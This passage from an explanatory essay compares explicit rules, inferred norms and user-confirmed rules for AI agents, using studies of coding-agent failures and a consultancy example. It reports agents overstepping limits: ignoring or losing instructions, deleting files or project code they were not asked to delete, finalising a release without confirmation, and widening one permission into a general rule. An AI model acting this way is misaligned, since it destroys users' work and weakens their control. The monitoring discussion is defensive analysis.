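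The causes that Tang and colleagues assigned are somewhat more useful for comparing rules with inference. They attributed 36.5% of episodes to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 15.4% to a vague or incomplete instruction. If that is roughly right, better compliance with existing instructions would prevent more complaints than additional instructions would. But the cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time, and the cause of 26.9% of episodes couldn't be determined from the conversation.

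Broken constraints also made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes per user message fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obeying a developer's constraints, which is harder to measure. Broken constraints accounted for 49.5% of episodes on the command line, compared with 32.3% in editors. This is a concern for anyone who relies on written rules to control agents that work with little supervision, although command-line and editor users also used different agents for different tasks.

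In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. The agent did damage that was hard to reverse in just 11, and most of those involved an agent acting without permission, such as finalising a release without confirmation. Developers may have prevented worse damage by objecting early. When the conversation showed that a problem had been solved, the agent had usually needed a correction first.

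### Instructions that agents ignored or lost

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of more serious cases, in which coding agents destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or were open to attacks that could make them do so. In 56 of the reports, the agent didn't follow the user's explicit instruction. The reports come from people who had a reason to write one, so they also can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

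Agents ignored the instruction in 38 of the 56 reports. One agent explained that it concentrates on the problem and tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 reports, including some of those 38, the agent no longer had the instruction. When a session gets too long for a model to process, the software running it shortens the earlier conversation, and a rule from the first message can disappear. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model can't solve this by itself. Keeping the rules in a file and adding them back after each shortening should help.

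A larger group of 130 reports involved an action that didn't match what the user wanted. In one, the user asked the agent to archive files and it deleted them. In another, the user asked it to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The second request already stated the limit, so another rule might have made no difference.

One practical advantage of a written rule is that a second program can check whether the agent follows it. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a user told an agent to use a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code itself. A second model monitoring the session detected this and sent a reminder, and the agent then used the tool. The agent returned to the user's request in 87.8% of sessions that received one reminder about straying from it. A model judged whether the agent had recovered by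 looking at only the next 15 steps, so some agents may have strayed again later.

A monitor can also look for breaches of an inferred norm, but it must first infer the norm, and it may make the same mistake as the agent.

### No client messages after six

Suppose a small consultancy never messages clients after six in the evening, and it now has an agent that sends them updates. The team could give the agent an explicit rule, let it infer the habit, or have it propose a rule and ask the team to confirm it.

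A team can state a norm as an explicit rule by adding a line to the agent's instructions, such as "Don't message clients after 6 p.m." Anyone on the team can read the rule and object to it, and a simple program can check it against the times of sent messages. The team could even have its email software hold late messages, so that the rule would be enforced even if the agent forgot it.

The line fails in cases its author didn't consider. At half past six, it may still be morning for a client in California. At eight, a client's website may go down. A client may write at ten past six to ask for a file that is ready to send. An agent that follows the line literally would message none of these clients, and software that holds late messages would make the same mistake. With "because clients complained about being disturbed in the evening" added to the line, a good model would probably get all three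 cases right.

**As an inference.** Without a rule, the agent can look at past messages. Say that it finds 40 messages to clients, none sent after six. Suppose that 10% of messages would go out after six if there were no norm, and 1% if there were one. The probability of finding no late messages is then

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015 \text{ without the norm}, \qquad 0.99^{40} \approx 0.67 \text{ with it}$$

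If the agent initially gives the norm a probability of 0.2, the 40 messages raise it to about 0.92. This looks like strong evidence, but the calculation leaves out another explanation, which is that everybody goes home at six. In that case, there would also be almost no late messages, and nobody would mind if the agent sent one. Suppose the agent gives the norm a probability of 0.2, gives 0.4 to people working late without a norm, and gives 0.4 to people simply going home. If late messages are as rare in the last case as under the norm, then

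$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{40 messages}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.67}{0.2 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 0.015 + 0.4 \times 0.67} \approx 0.33$$

More messages of the same kind won't help much, because they fit both explanations equally well. The agent needs evidence that fits one better than the other. If colleagues write to each other at eight in the evening but leave their replies to clients until morning, going home early can't be the reason the clients wait. A manager's remark to a colleague that something "could have waited until tomorrow" would be even better evidence, like the reprimand in the cafeteria.

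An agent that infers the habit can also infer its exceptions. It may find that somebody once called a client at nine about an outage and was thanked. Without such a precedent, it has to rely on what most offices would do. The team has no written rule to read or correct, and may learn what the agent concluded only when a client asks why an urgent message arrived the next morning.

The agent can also infer a rule and ask the team to confirm it. It might write, "Nobody has messaged a client after 6 p.m. in the past two months, though you often write to each other later. Should I hold client messages until morning, and are there exceptions?" If the manager confirms the rule and adds that 6 p.m. means the client's local time and that outages are an exception, the agent records the rule with those details, the manager's name and the date.

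This follows the principle in OpenAI's angry email example, since the agent doesn't treat its prediction as a decision the manager has made. It also gives the team a written rule without anyone having to think of it first.

Such a question can be worthwhile even when a question about a single message isn't. Suppose a question costs 5, a wrongly timed message costs 20, and the agent is 90% sure of the norm. The expected loss on one evening is

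$$(1 - 0.9) \times 20 = 2$$

so the agent shouldn't interrupt anyone about it. But if it would otherwise make the same choice every evening without learning whether it was right, the expected loss reaches 6 by the third evening. One question that settles the matter for good is then the cheaper option.

Confirmation can go wrong too. A busy manager may say yes without thinking, especially if the agent asks about every habit it notices. The manager may also be describing a personal preference that the rest of the team doesn't share. And the agent may record more than the manager agreed to, as Claude did when it turned permission for one deletion into a general rule. The agent should therefore propose the narrowest rule that fits the evidence and show the manager the exact wording it will save.

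A confirmed rule can also go out of date. If the team takes on a client who prefers evening messages, an agent that learns from how colleagues behave may notice the change after a few weeks, while one that only follows the saved rule will keep holding its messages until morning. Recording when the rule was confirmed helps, because the agent can ask again when the rule is old or when colleagues start to break it.

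The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Explicit rule | Inference | Inferred rule confirmed by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases the author thought of, and similar ones if the rule includes its reason | Any case, but least reliable for local habits and rare conditions | Habits the agent has noticed, plus the exceptions the user mentions |
| Auditability | High: people can read it, and software can check it | Low, unless the agent reports its conclusions | High, if the agent saves the exact wording and who approved it |
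| Cost | Somebody's time to write and update it, and lower accuracy when the list gets long | Little effort for users at first, but more mistakes to notice and correct | One interruption per rule, and some effort to keep it current |
| Adaptation | None until somebody edits it | Continuous, but an update to the model can change the result | Only when the agent asks again or somebody edits it |
| Typical failure | The agent ignores it, loses it in a long session, or applies it where it makes no sense | The agent mistakes a habit for a norm, or acts on a wish nobody had | A user approves a rule that is too broad or isn't shared by the team |
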